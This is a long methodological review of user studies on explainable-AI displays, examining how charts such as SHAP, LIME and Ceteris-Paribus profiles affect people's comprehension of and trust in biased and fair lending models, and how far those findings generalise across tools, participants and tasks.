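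The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions in that comparison. They designed the version with numbers in response to the results of the first six surveys, and reused the answers of people who had seen ordinary Ceteris-Paribus profiles in those surveys. Both groups came from the same recruitment website and met the same conditions, so they should have been broadly similar. But they took part at different times, and the people available on the website may have changed in the meantime.

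The numbers also changed how the chart looked and how people used it, and either change could have affected trust. In the hidden-bias experiment, trust differed by .20 between two charts of the same model, although comprehension differed by only .07. If a chart's design can change trust that much with almost no change in comprehension, it could account for most of the .26 difference in trust in the explicit-values experiment.

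Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) found a similar effect of presentation in *Explaining Models*. They tested four types of explanation on more than 160 online workers, who considered some types inherently less fair than others. A chart with precise numbers might make even a fair lender look harsher.

Irrelevant detail can instead raise trust. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people the predictions of a model meant to identify who would pass the US bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. One group saw the candidates' profiles and the model's decisions. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy, and a third saw all of this plus graphs of each candidate's scores and descriptions of similar candidates.

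Everything on the screen was true, but none of it showed how the model worked. The model's 93.7% accuracy looked impressive but was lower than the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that every candidate would pass. People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the least. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%.

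These results fit the idea that people trust a biased model more when they don't notice the bias. In the group given the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned possible problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. But nobody in any group correctly described how the model made its predictions, and Correll and colleagues didn't give a comprehension quiz. The extra material may have distracted people from the bias, made the model look more scientific, or both.

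Comprehension might also have played a part in the hidden-bias experiment. Kaufman's three quiz questions didn't test whether people knew that the model treats men and women differently. Someone could correctly identify what affected each of the seven decisions without noticing the pattern across them. The extra graphs may have made that pattern harder to see while leaving quiz scores almost unchanged. If so, the chart lowered the kind of comprehension that matters most here.

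### The missing fair-model group

Showing both versions of the Ceteris-Paribus profiles for the fair model as well would help to separate these possibilities, because comprehension and model quality would then vary independently. If people simply dislike the numbers, trust should fall for the fair model too.

The fair-model experiment doesn't fill this gap, because it used only one chart, which was designed to be easy to understand. People who saw this chart trusted the fair model more than the biased one, but they may not have needed to understand the chart to do so. The matched man and woman differed only in sex, so people may simply have noticed whether the model treated the two alike. Some women may also have trusted the fair model more because they thought it would give them a loan.

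An experiment with all four groups would need to be fairly large. Suppose the numbers lower trust in the biased model by .26 standard deviations and raise trust in the fair one by .13, a difference of .39 between the two effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 206 people in each group, or roughly 825 in total, which is the number Kaufman's team recruited for all 11 surveys.

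### How certain the effects are

The published *p*-values make the results of the three experiments look more certain than they probably are. When researchers compare two groups of *n* people whose averages differ by *d* standard deviations, the test statistic is approximately

*t* = *d* × √(*n* ÷ 2)

With 75 people in each group, the .22 difference in bias perception in the explicit-values experiment gives a *t* of about 1.35 and a *p*-value of .18, but Kaufman and colleagues report *p* < .001.

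One possible explanation is that the tests treated each person's answers to the seven scenarios as if they came from seven people. Each group would then have 525 sets of answers rather than 75, and *t* would be about 3.56, which does give a *p*-value below .001. The paper doesn't say whether these tests used one total per person or one score per scenario, though it analyses trust by scenario when it examines behavioural alignment.

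Answers from the same person are not independent. Someone who distrusts the model's training data in one scenario will probably distrust it in the next, since it is the same data. If *k* is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them, the effective sample size in each group is

*nk* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With 75 people giving seven answers each, the effective sample size is 525 if a person's answers are unrelated, 131 if they correlate at .5, 91 if they correlate at .8, and 75 if each person gives the same answer all seven times. The table shows how this correlation affects the results.

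| Result | Size | Reported *p* | 75 people | 525 unrelated answers | Answers correlated at .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values: bias perception | .22 | < .001 | .18 | < .001 | .08 |
| Explicit values: trust | −.26 | < .001 | .11 | < .001 | .04 |
| Fair model: bias perception | −.33 | < .001 | .045 | < .001 | .008 |
| Fair model: trust | .44 | < .001 | .008 | < .001 | < .001 |
| Hidden bias: bias perception | −.27 | < .001 | .10 | < .001 | .03 |
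| Hidden bias: trust | .20 | < .001 | .22 | .001 | .11 |

If the researchers calculated the effect sizes from each person's total score, the column for 75 people gives the right *p*-value. If they calculated them from individual scenarios, the right *p*-value depends on how strongly each person's answers correlate, and would usually lie between the values in the columns for 75 people and 525 unrelated answers.

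These calculations are approximate because the researchers used a rank-based test, which can give a different answer when scores are far from a bell curve. Counting each scenario as a separate person also doesn't explain all the reported *p*-values. The comprehension difference of .07 in the hidden-bias experiment has a reported *p*-value below .01, but even 525 independent answers per group would give a *p*-value of about .26.

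However one counts the sample, the explicit values clearly raised comprehension, and people clearly trusted the fair model more than the biased one. The fall in trust caused by explicit values is much less certain. With 75 people per group, its 95% interval runs from a fall of .58 standard deviations to a rise of .06. The correlation of −.28 in the surveys comes from 438 people's total scores and is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be confounded.

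### A bias that people were ready to see

Every participant could see that sex was one of the model's features. Kaufman and colleagues point out that gender bias in AI is widely known, so seeing the word "sex" may have been enough to make people suspicious. Some participants called even the fair model discriminatory because it included sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants judged the model they saw discriminatory, whether it was the fair or the biased one. The researchers suggest that a dataset with only two sexes may have made these participants feel excluded.

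This suspicion can't easily explain the differences between groups, because sex appeared on both charts in each experiment. But seeing sex on the chart may have made the bias unusually easy to recognise. Suppose a model instead used postcodes, which were closely related to race. An officer could learn how much each postcode added or subtracted and still not realise that the model was treating racial groups differently. She would score well on the quiz without learning anything that lowered her trust.

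The researchers also tested only one biased model and one fair one, each with a few features, so they can't say how severe a bias has to be before understanding it lowers trust, or whether people would notice the bias among dozens of features. A model can have several faults at once, and Dodge and colleagues found that different types of explanation may be better at exposing different fairness problems. A loan officer with a chart of individual decisions might notice that the model treated two similar applicants differently, but miss that it rejects nearly all women.

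## Whether findings carry over to other explanation tools

A bank that reads about the biased loan model may well use a chart that nobody has tested. To predict how its loan officers will react, the bank needs to know how much the results depend on the particular charts in the experiments, and recruiting more participants doesn't help much with this.

If researchers show 400 people a SHAP chart and record how much each person's trust changes, they can estimate the average response to that chart quite precisely. But another tool could have a different effect, and any claim about explanation tools in general has to account for that.

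Let τ² be the variance of the true effects of different tools, and σ² the variance between people who see the same tool. If researchers pick *k* tools at random and divide *n* people evenly among them, the variance of the average effect is

τ² ÷ *k* + σ² ÷ *n*

Adding more people to a study shrinks only the second term. The table is based on assumed standard deviations of 1 for people's changes in trust and 0.2 for the tools' effects.

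| Tools | People | 95% margin of error | Chance of a false claim about tools in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | ±.40 | 63% |
| 1 | 4,000 | ±.39 | 88% |
| 6 | 400 | ±.19 | 31% |
| 6 | 4,000 | ±.16 | 71% |
| 20 | 400 | ±.13 | 14% |

The last column shows how often a researcher would wrongly find an effect if tools had no effect on average and the test treated people as the only source of variation. This rate should be 5%. It is far higher here, and it rises as more people are added, because a larger sample makes the test more likely to pick up differences specific to the few tools in the study.

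Herbert Clark made this argument about words in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). A psychologist who compares 20 nouns with 20 verbs has sampled words as well as people, and needs to allow for variation in both before drawing a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. In *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the point to the photographs and stories that social psychologists use. Yarkoni argues in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) that much of psychology has the same problem. One of his examples is a memory experiment that dozens of laboratories repeated with the same video of a robbery.

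Someone who only wants to choose between charts that a study has tested doesn't need its findings to carry over to other tools. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested three types of SHAP chart on 546 people. A bank choosing among the three can use the results directly, at least for similar people and tasks.

### Scores for six displays

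The six surveys of existing charts in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* covered five tools. SHAP supplied two of the six displays: a waterfall plot, which stacks the feature effects in steps, and a force plot, which lines them up in a single bar. Four of the six displays are explicit, meaning they state how strongly each feature pushed the output and in which direction. People have to infer this from the other two, Ceteris-Paribus profiles and Anchors.

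| Display | Feature effects | Comprehension | Bias perception | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | explicit | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | explicit | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | explicit | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | explicit | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus | implicit | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | implicit | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Across the six displays, average comprehension and average trust correlate at about −.76, but with only six data points the estimate is imprecise (95% interval −.97 to .14, *p* ≈ .08). Among the four explicit displays, the correlation is −.04. Kaufman and colleagues do not report these correlations, which are calculated here from their published averages.

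The negative relationship between comprehension and trust across displays comes entirely from the gap between the explicit and implicit groups. The explicit displays average 39.0 for comprehension and 49.9 for trust, while the implicit displays average 23.5 and 56.1. For generalising to other tools, the six displays are therefore closer to two data points than to six.

But the near-zero correlation among the explicit displays doesn't show that comprehension makes no difference, because their comprehension scores span only 4.9 points. If trust fell by about 0.4 points for each additional point of comprehension, as the gap implies, the best-understood explicit display would score only 2 points lower on trust than the worst-understood one. The published test for differences in trust implies that each display's average has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a 2-point difference would be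 too small to detect reliably.

We also can't tell from these averages which difference between the two groups of displays matters. Both implicit displays show what the model would do with altered inputs, while all four explicit ones present the output as a sum of contributions. The groups therefore differ in explicitness, in whether they show altered inputs, and in whether they break the output into a sum, and any of these could affect trust.

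The quiz may favour the explicit group too. Of LIME's 41.2 points, 27.8 came from the question about which factors pushed the model towards yes or no, which LIME shows with colour and position. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that Ceteris-Paribus profiles were not designed to state each feature's importance. Anchors might score near the top on a quiz about whether changing the applicant's education would change the decision, since its rules show people which features they can ignore.

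Trust correlates more consistently with perceived bias than with comprehension, at −.96 across all six displays and −.85 across the explicit four. Some of this correlation must come from overlap between the questions about trust and those about bias. Comprehension correlates with perceived bias at .81 across the six displays but only −.09 across the explicit four, a weakness it shares with the link between comprehension and trust.

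The small number of displays is less of a problem for the correlation between individual people's scores, because most of that correlation comes from differences between people who saw the same display. Each display provides its own estimate of the relationship, which could be steep for one display and flat for another. Kaufman and colleagues published their data, so anyone could calculate a slope for each of the six displays and see how much they vary.

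### From tools to design characteristics

Because results for particular tools might not generalise, Kaufman and colleagues studied what the tools have in common. They searched four surveys of explanation tools and an online list, and kept the tools that anyone could download and run, which gave them 26 displays from 20 tools. One researcher examined progressively larger groups of displays to categorise how each one shows the effect of an individual feature on a single prediction, and agreed the categories with the others.

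The resulting taxonomy describes every display by 27 yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether colour shows the direction of a feature's effect, whether bars show its size, whether the prediction appears as a number, and whether the display shows alternative inputs. The researchers chose their six displays to cover most of these characteristics. They then changed some of them in the three experiments on the loan model, for instance by adding numbers to Ceteris-Paribus profiles.

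This makes generalising easier in principle. A bank can apply the finding that explicit numbers help people understand to its own chart, which it couldn't do with a LIME score of 41.2. It also partly separates the effects of different characteristics. Comprehension rose when numbers were added to a Ceteris-Paribus profile that kept its graphs and alternative inputs, so explicitness probably accounts for at least some of the gap in the surveys.

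However, the team made that change to only one display. Numbers may make more difference to Ceteris-Paribus profiles, where people otherwise have to judge the height of a curve by eye, than to a rule from Anchors. The same variance formula applies, but *k* is now the number of displays in which researchers have tested the characteristic, which is 1 here.

The experiment on hiding bias is harder to turn into a design rule, because one chart had extra graphs and the other had lost its axes. Any difference in trust between the two charts could come from the extra graphs, the missing axes or the overall complexity.

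The surveys can't fill this gap statistically, because six displays allow estimates of at most five differences, far fewer than the 27 characteristics. Even a survey of all 26 displays couldn't separate the effects of all 27. Characteristics may also work differently in combination, which makes the problem harder. For example, most people might read a red bar as "bad" unless a label beside it says "increases your chance of a loan".

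The taxonomy also covers only some kinds of explanation. For example, its 26 displays do not include a written paragraph about each applicant, which a bank's software might produce.

### Identical numbers on every chart

Real tools differ in how they calculate an explanation as well as in how they display it. LIME and SHAP, for instance, may rank different features as most important. Kaufman and colleagues deliberately removed differences in calculation by giving every display the same feature order and contribution values for each applicant, with SHAP's order as the default.

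Keeping the content the same in every chart was sensible for a study of visual design. If one chart had shown sex as the largest factor and another had shown education, nobody could have told whether people were responding to the layout or the content. But it means that the study compares displays, not the methods that compute explanations. LIME's high comprehension score is therefore evidence for LIME's layout, and can't be used to infer whether LIME's own calculations would have led people to understand the model equally well or to notice its bias.

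In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, each of the seven scenarios paired one explanation method with one topic, so the effects of method and topic cannot be separated.

Layout can affect how well people understand an explanation, even when the numbers are identical. Collaris and colleagues showed people SHAP values for house prices as a plain bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot. Based on their statistical model, a typical person would answer basic questions about which features mattered correctly 87% of the time with the bar chart, 88% with the waterfall plot and 77% with the force plot. The force plot's disadvantage faded for people who had already seen one of the other charts, so it may partly reflect unfamiliarity. In the loan surveys, however, the waterfall and force plots differed by only one point.

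The same team then redesigned the two more elaborate plots. The new waterfall plot read from top to bottom, and the new force plot put positive effects on the right, where most people would expect them. Neither change produced a notable improvement, which suggests that a plausible design rule can fail even within one family of charts.

### Changing the content and the format separately

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, compared two ways of calculating explanations and two formats for presenting them. They explained QCancer, an algorithm that estimates patients' risk of cancer, to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

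The two methods were SHAP and Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 replaces a single feature with a healthy baseline value and records how much the prediction changes. The score for feature *i* is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ᵢ), where *f*(*x*) is the patient's predicted risk and *x*₋ᵢ is the same patient with feature *i* set to its baseline. SHAP averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

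A fictional 65-year-old heavy smoker has an estimated 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. According to Occlusion-1, difficulty swallowing adds 30.8 percentage points, age 28.7, indigestion 22.1, smoking 17.7 and loss of appetite 11.3, while her weight subtracts 2.2. These add up to 108 points, over three times her total risk. The figures are correct. Each symptom raises the risk much more in combination with the others, so removing any one of them removes a large part of the risk. But someone who reads the chart as a sum, as they reasonably could with SHAP, will badly misunderstand it.

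Everyone in the study saw SHAP charts. Half also saw Occlusion-1 charts, and the other half saw Occlusion-1 results as a bulleted list. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The table compares the Occlusion-1 versions with the SHAP chart.

| | Occlusion-1 chart (different content) | Occlusion-1 text (different content and format) |
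|---|---|---|
| Public: felt understanding | .04 (−.37 to .45) | .80 (.42 to 1.19) |
| Public: trust | .39 (−.03 to .80) | .46 (.12 to .81) |
| Students: felt understanding | .51 (−.07 to 1.09) | .67 (.18 to 1.16) |
| Students: trust | .57 (.04 to 1.10) | .23 (−.25 to .71) |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor. This fits the public's felt understanding, which rose only when the explanation came as text, but it fits trust less well. In an average of the public and student results that gives more weight to the more precise one, changing only the content raised trust by about .46 points, with an interval from .13 to .79. When only the format changed, members of the public trusted the text slightly more than the Occlusion-1 chart and students trusted it slightly less, but both differences were well within the margin of error.

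The study didn't include a text version of SHAP because the researchers couldn't think of one that would be both faithful and readable. So it can't show whether text would have helped SHAP as much as it seemed to help Occlusion-1.

People also learned little about what the percentages meant. When asked to pick the right definition from four options, a typical participant had a 24% to 39% chance of being right, depending on the group and method, compared with 25% for guessing. Most could name the most important feature, so they had read the explanations, but too few understood the percentages for that to explain much of the difference in trust. Trust in the explanation also may not carry over to the algorithm.

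Rago and colleagues wrote up 19 fictional patients for the main test. Their models of the ratings treat these patients as a sample and allow for variation between them, which supports generalising to other patients of the same sort. They couldn't do the same for explanation methods because they tested only two, SHAP and Occlusion-1, so the results apply to those two.

### A fully crossed comparison

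Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, tested three types of explanation (feature attributions, if-then rules and counterfactuals), each shown either as bars or as a bulleted list. He recruited 280 people online to estimate, with an AI's help, either strangers' risk of obesity or defendants' risk of reoffending. Each topic had a separate group of 20 people for each of the six combinations of type and format, and another 20 who saw no explanation.

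To test comprehension, Delaunay asked people to tick the features that the AI had used and measured precision, the share of ticked features that appeared in the explanation. Median precision was about .9 with rules in the obesity task and above .5 with feature attributions in both tasks. With counterfactuals it was around .3, no better than without an explanation.

These scores measure how closely people's answers match the explanation, which puts counterfactual explanations at a disadvantage. A counterfactual might mention only family history and exercise. Someone who also ticks diet loses marks, even though the AI may well use diet and nothing in the explanation suggests otherwise.

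The best format depended on the type of explanation. In the obesity task, people recalled more features from written rules and attributions than from drawn ones, but the reverse was true for counterfactuals. A researcher who had tested only rules would have recommended text, which would have been wrong for counterfactuals.

Despite the large differences in precision, questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly by type of explanation or by format in either task. Delaunay still suggests that people tend to trust a model more when they understand it less. He bases this on how often people in the obesity task changed their answer to match the AI's. Written rules were associated with better comprehension and less switching than drawn rules, and the reverse was true for counterfactuals.

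This is weak evidence for an inverse relationship. Two of the 36 tests in the table of trust results have a *p*-value below .05, about as many as chance alone would produce. With 20 people in each combination, the study could also have missed a real difference in rated trust. The results are still evidence against the idea that improving people's ability to name features always changes their trust by a large amount, whichever tool is used.

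### Eight kinds of explanation

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more kinds of explanation than any of these teams. They had 286 online workers answer 14 questions about imaginary people's preferences and decisions, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was wrong five times. People saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The researchers wrote every explanation by hand, so the experiment tested styles of explanation rather than the output of actual tools.

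Afterwards, participants filled in the Jian trust questionnaire and a 30-item questionnaire about how understandable and useful the explanations were.

| Type of explanation | Rated explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the key feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance scores | 167 | 61.8 |
| Percentage of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
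| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

Silva and colleagues found that explainability and trust correlated at .56 across individuals. To their surprise, no type of explanation produced significantly more trust than any other. They still concluded that a more explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy.

That conclusion has to rest on the comparison between types, because people who rate everything highly could produce the correlation between individuals. Random assignment spreads these people evenly across the types, so they affect the averages in the table much less. The averages correlate at about .55, nearly the same as for individuals. But with only eight types, the 95% interval is wide, from −.25 to .91.

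The size of the differences doesn't settle the question either. Moving from probabilities to counterfactuals raised explainability by 32 points. If the relationship between explainability and trust across individuals were entirely causal, that gain should have raised trust by about 6 points. The actual difference was 3.4 points, give or take about 4, which is compatible with both the full effect and no effect.

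The ranking of explanation types also doesn't carry over reliably. Counterfactuals had the highest explainability rating here, but in Delaunay's study they were the least useful for naming features. In a loan-decision experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that counterfactuals tended to lower people's understanding of the interface, including the explanation.

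Part of the disagreement comes from using "counterfactual" for different kinds of explanation. Silva's counterfactuals were sentences that named the agent's second choice and described what would have led to it. Delaunay's listed changes to a person's features, with a bar showing the effect of each. Explanations of the same type can differ as much as two separate tools do, so one example of each type is not enough to rank the types.

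### What a better sample would contain

How many tools researchers need to test depends on how much trust differs between tools. In the loan surveys, average trust has a standard deviation of about 3 points between displays after subtracting the variation expected by chance. That is .14 of the standard deviation between people. The same calculation gives about .10 for Silva's eight explanation types. Both estimates are rough, and the second could easily be zero.

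So tools may not differ enormously in how much trust they produce on average, but the effect of understanding could still vary between them. A display that makes bias obvious and one that hides it could both produce moderate trust in most people, yet have opposite effects on those who read them carefully.

To measure this, researchers could take 20 displays and train a random half of the people who see each one, as in the training experiments described earlier. Suppose the effect of training varies between displays with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 800 people, 40 per display, the average effect would have a margin of error of about ±0.16 standard deviations. If all 800 people used the same display, the margin for displays in general would be about ±0.42, and the researchers couldn't calculate it, because a single display gives no information about how much the effect varies between displays.

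The analysis should also estimate that variation. For people using display *j*, let

T = *a*ⱼ + (*b* + *u*ⱼ)C + error

where C is 1 for people with training and 0 for the rest, *a*ⱼ is trust without training, *b* is the average effect of training across displays, and *u*ⱼ is how far this display departs from that average. Suppose *b* is −.30 and *u* has a standard deviation of .20. Then even with unlimited data, the effect for a new display could plausibly lie anywhere from −.69 to .09. The average would be clearly negative, and the bank's own chart might still show no effect.

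To represent explanation tools in general, the 20 displays should include written explanations, rules and explanations of a model's overall behaviour, as well as popular bar charts. Some displays should show the values their own method computes, so that the study can detect differences between LIME and SHAP. Others should show identical values in different formats. Showing each method's values in every format, where possible, would avoid the missing combination in Rago's study.

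Researchers could also use the taxonomy to generate displays instead of picking existing ones. A program could randomly switch explicit numbers, colour, bars and alternative inputs on or off for each participant, leaving out combinations that make no sense. Every participant would then contribute to the estimate for every characteristic, and the estimate for explicit numbers would be an average over many designs rather than based on one altered chart.

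Researchers often test only a few displays because adding more would require more participants. Collaris and colleagues calculated that they would need about 100 more participants for each additional chart. That calculation is right for their purpose of comparing each chart with the others. An experiment to estimate an average across displays doesn't need enough people to rank them, so it can divide the same number of participants among many more displays.

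## Whether findings carry over to other people, tasks and AI systems

Suppose a bank tests a chart explaining its scoring model on online volunteers and finds that people who come to understand the chart trust the model less. This finding may lack external validity for the bank, because its loan officers are a different group of people, they decide about real applicants, and next year they may be using a language model instead of a scoring model.

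The experiment's result might not hold for the bank if the people, the explanation, the outcome or the setting differ from those in the experiment. The bank needs to know the size of the effect to decide whether training is worth the money, but only its direction to find out whether officers would become more sceptical of a biased model. Applying the direction to a new setting requires weaker assumptions than applying the size.

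### Adjusting for a different mix of people

If an explanation affects novices and experienced users differently, its average effect depends on how many of each there are. To predict the average for a new group, we can weight the effect in each subgroup by that subgroup's share of the new group:

average effect = (share of novices × effect on novices) + (share of experienced users × effect on experienced users)

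Suppose an explanation raises trust by .4 standard deviations among novices and by .1 among experienced users. In an experiment where 80% of participants are novices, the average effect is .8 × .4 + .2 × .1, or .34. In a bank where 20% of users are novices, it is .2 × .4 + .8 × .1, or .16. The average effect is less than half as large in the bank, even though the effect on each group is the same.

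The prediction is also less certain than the original result. With 400 people in the experiment, half of whom saw the explanation, the original estimate of .34 has a margin of error of about ±.20. The predicted .16 has a margin of about ±.35, because it depends mostly on the 80 experienced users. The bank couldn't rule out that the explanation has no effect on its officers' trust, or even lowers it.

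The average effect can also change direction from one group to another. In the earlier example of a biased model, the officer who expected a decent model loses .75 points of trust when she learns half of what there is to know about it, while her suspicious colleague gains .5. If 80% of volunteers are like the first officer and the rest are like her colleague, average trust falls by .50. In a bank where those proportions are reversed, it rises by .25.

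The weighting rule fails if the groups differ in something else that changes the effect. For example, experienced volunteers and experienced officers may have used models equally often, but the officers may also have seen one make a serious mistake. The rule also can't cover kinds of people or situations missing from the experiment, because there is no measured effect to weight.

The prediction can also fail if researchers group people by something the explanation has changed. Suppose a chart lowers trust only among people who understand the model. The bank would need to weight that effect by the share of officers who would understand the model after seeing the chart, not the share who understand it today. Even then, confounders such as numeracy and attention could make the prediction wrong.

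### Who takes part in the studies

Many studies don't provide the information needed to reweight their results. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies of explanations published between 2012 and mid-2022. Of these, 99 didn't report their participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 sampled only Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. Eleven had mixed samples, and nine had only people from other countries.

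Despite this, 75 of the 107 papers contained conclusions about people or users in general. Cheng and colleagues, for example, wrote that people don't fully trust algorithms even when they better understand how the algorithms work. Peters and Carman counted a paper if it had even one such sentence, so some researchers may have intended a narrower claim than they wrote.

Peters and Carman think culture could matter because people from different cultures explain behaviour differently. In psychological studies, Americans tended to explain what someone did by that person's beliefs or character, while people in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often pointed to social norms or circumstances. Most explanations of AI resemble the ones Americans tended to give, because they describe what happened inside the model. Of the 206 papers, 183 focused on such explanations, and only seven considered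 explanations that mention things like social rules or the system's role.

A cultural difference in how people respond to the two kinds of explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of the papers tested it. Explaining why a man robbed a bank is very different from explaining why a model refused a loan, so findings about the first may not apply to the second.

Sample size was another weakness. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, analysed 220 papers from the same literature search. In 194 of them, the researchers gave no reason for their sample size, and in 150 they drew conclusions that went beyond the people studied. A larger sample wouldn't necessarily have justified those conclusions, because people recruited through one website may all differ from loan officers in the same way.

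### Which users gained more

Truss and colleagues made the most detailed recent comparison of different users in their experiment with charts accompanied by language-model texts. They asked participants how often they used explanation tools, on a scale from never to very frequently. With each step up the scale, the text's effect was .156 points smaller on perceived understanding and .133 points smaller on trust. Over two steps, the effect on trust shrinks by .27 points, which is about the size of the text's average effect.

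People who often used AI in general showed the opposite pattern. The gain in trust was .189 points larger for each step up in how often they used AI. It was also larger for people with more education, although education made no clear difference to the gain in understanding.

Some of these differences are less certain than they look, because the tests assumed that the text had the same effect on everyone with the same level of experience or education. When Truss and colleagues allowed the effect to vary from person to person, the confidence intervals for the average effects became about 60% wider. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the intervals for the differences between users widened by the same percentage.

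| Characteristic | Gain affected | Published *p* | Approximate *p* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of explanation tools | Understanding | < .001 | .006 |
| Use of explanation tools | Trust | < .001 | .005 |
| Use of AI in general | Trust | .002 | .05 |
| Education | Trust | .014 | .13 |

The result for explanation tools is robust, the result for general AI use is borderline, and the result for education could easily be due to chance. All of these analyses were exploratory.

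Even the result for explanation tools may not mean that experienced users learned less from the text. They tended to rate their understanding higher overall, and someone who already rates their understanding of the charts 5 out of 5 can't give a higher rating when the text is added. The scenario people found easiest to understand, predicting someone's job, also had the smallest gain in understanding.

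A bank would have trouble applying these results to its own staff. About 95% of the participants used AI at least weekly, and only about six people used it less often. If most of the bank's officers rarely use AI, any prediction about them would depend on those six. Also, 59% of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for online volunteers. Some may have counted ordinary chatbots as explanation tools.

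### Differences between men and women

In Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment, the 147 men unexpectedly made larger errors than the 89 women and let the AI decide less often. Adjusting for education, age, experience with AI and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the difference. The researchers couldn't explain it, but they suggest that the women may have understood the model better and relied on it more as a result. They also mention factors they didn't measure, such as confidence or anxiety about AI.

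Whether a result carries over to a group with a different mix of men and women depends on whether explanations *affect* men and women differently. Röber and colleagues instead emphasise differences in average errors and reliance. Suppose men choose the AI 50% of the time without an explanation and 60% with one, while women go from 65% to 75%. Women rely on the AI more, but the explanation adds 10 percentage points for both. A bank with more women would then see more reliance overall but the same effect from explanations.

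In *Evaluating Explainable AI (XAI) in Terms of User Gender and Educational Background*, Reeder, Jensen and Ball (2023) studied gender and technical background together. They asked 60 people to imagine being a man called Steve and judge 25 cookie recipes that software had supposedly recommended to him. Each recipe came with a simple text explanation, a more technical one and a word cloud. Half of the men and half of the women had a degree or job in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or were studying computer science.

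The paper gives two conflicting versions of its main result. According to the introduction, background affected men's trust and understanding but not women's. According to the results section, it affected both men and women, with men with a technical background trusting the software less than other men, and women with a technical background trusting it more than other women.

Neither version has strong support. With 15 people in each of the four groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between men and women in the effect of background only if that difference was at least about 1.45 standard deviations. The analysis of which explanation people preferred counted 1,654 answers, but 60 people judging 25 recipes would give only 1,500. Reeder and colleagues write that their results "most likely generalize to all XAI", which is a broad claim to base on a study of imaginary cookie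 recommendations.

### Professionals

A professional can check an explanation against her own knowledge. Truss and colleagues describe research by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps helped factory inspectors look for faulty circuit boards. The inspectors' balanced accuracy, which gives faulty and sound boards equal weight, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, and they worked just as fast. An inspector can check whether the highlighted part is broken, whereas a volunteer who sees the same heatmap in a survey can only judge whether it looks convincing.

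Truss and colleagues also cite radiology research in which a language model's step-by-step explanations improved diagnoses more than its standard answers did. We can't infer from this how trust changed, because a radiologist could become more accurate by following a good model more often or by trusting it less when she spots a mistake.

Bad explanations can mislead experts too. In the experiment by Gallée and colleagues, radiologists tended to be more confident in wrong estimates when they saw fuller explanations.

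Professionals also start with different expectations from volunteers, and they are responsible for the result. A loan officer might set conditions for relying on a model, as the psychologists Kelly and colleagues interviewed did. She might understand the model and think it accurate, but still refuse to let it decide about an unusual applicant. So even if an experiment on volunteers without that responsibility correctly estimated the effect on professionals' trust, its estimate of the effect on their reliance could be wrong.

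### Different tasks and higher stakes

Some evidence suggests that the direction of an effect carries over from one task to another. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, the text raised both perceived understanding and trust in all seven scenarios. The gain in understanding ranged from .189 points for predicting someone's job to .528 for finding faults in circuit boards, but chance could explain the differences between scenarios. Texts about a single prediction and texts about a model's overall behaviour raised trust by almost the same amount.

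The seven scenarios had a lot in common, though. The same people rated all of them in one session, on the same scales, and the same language model wrote all the texts. Participants only rated what they saw, so the results can't show whether the effect would carry over to a task that requires a decision.

When participants do make decisions, they usually have little to lose. Röber and colleagues paid people £1.50 for a session of around 25 minutes, plus the chance of a gift card. In the exam-question experiment, Palod and colleagues paid $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. These payments give people a reason to concentrate, but a loan officer's mistake can cost the bank thousands of pounds or deny someone a home.

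Reweighting can't fix this, because nobody in these experiments faced high stakes. It's also unclear how higher stakes would change the results. An officer might read the chart more carefully and notice a bias that a volunteer would miss, so understanding would change her trust more. Or she might simply follow bank policy, so her trust in the model would have little effect on what she does.

Researchers could vary the stakes by offering some people a much larger bonus. That would show whether the effect of understanding depends on how much people stand to gain, but not what happens when their mistakes harm someone else.

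### Months of use

Reeder and colleagues tracked trust over a single session in which five of the 25 recipes came with obviously wrong explanations, such as one for cookies that seemed to describe pulled pork. Trust fell after each wrong explanation and then recovered, while ratings of understanding stayed somewhat lower, especially after the third. They conclude that the mistakes did no long-term damage to trust, but they measured it only within that session.

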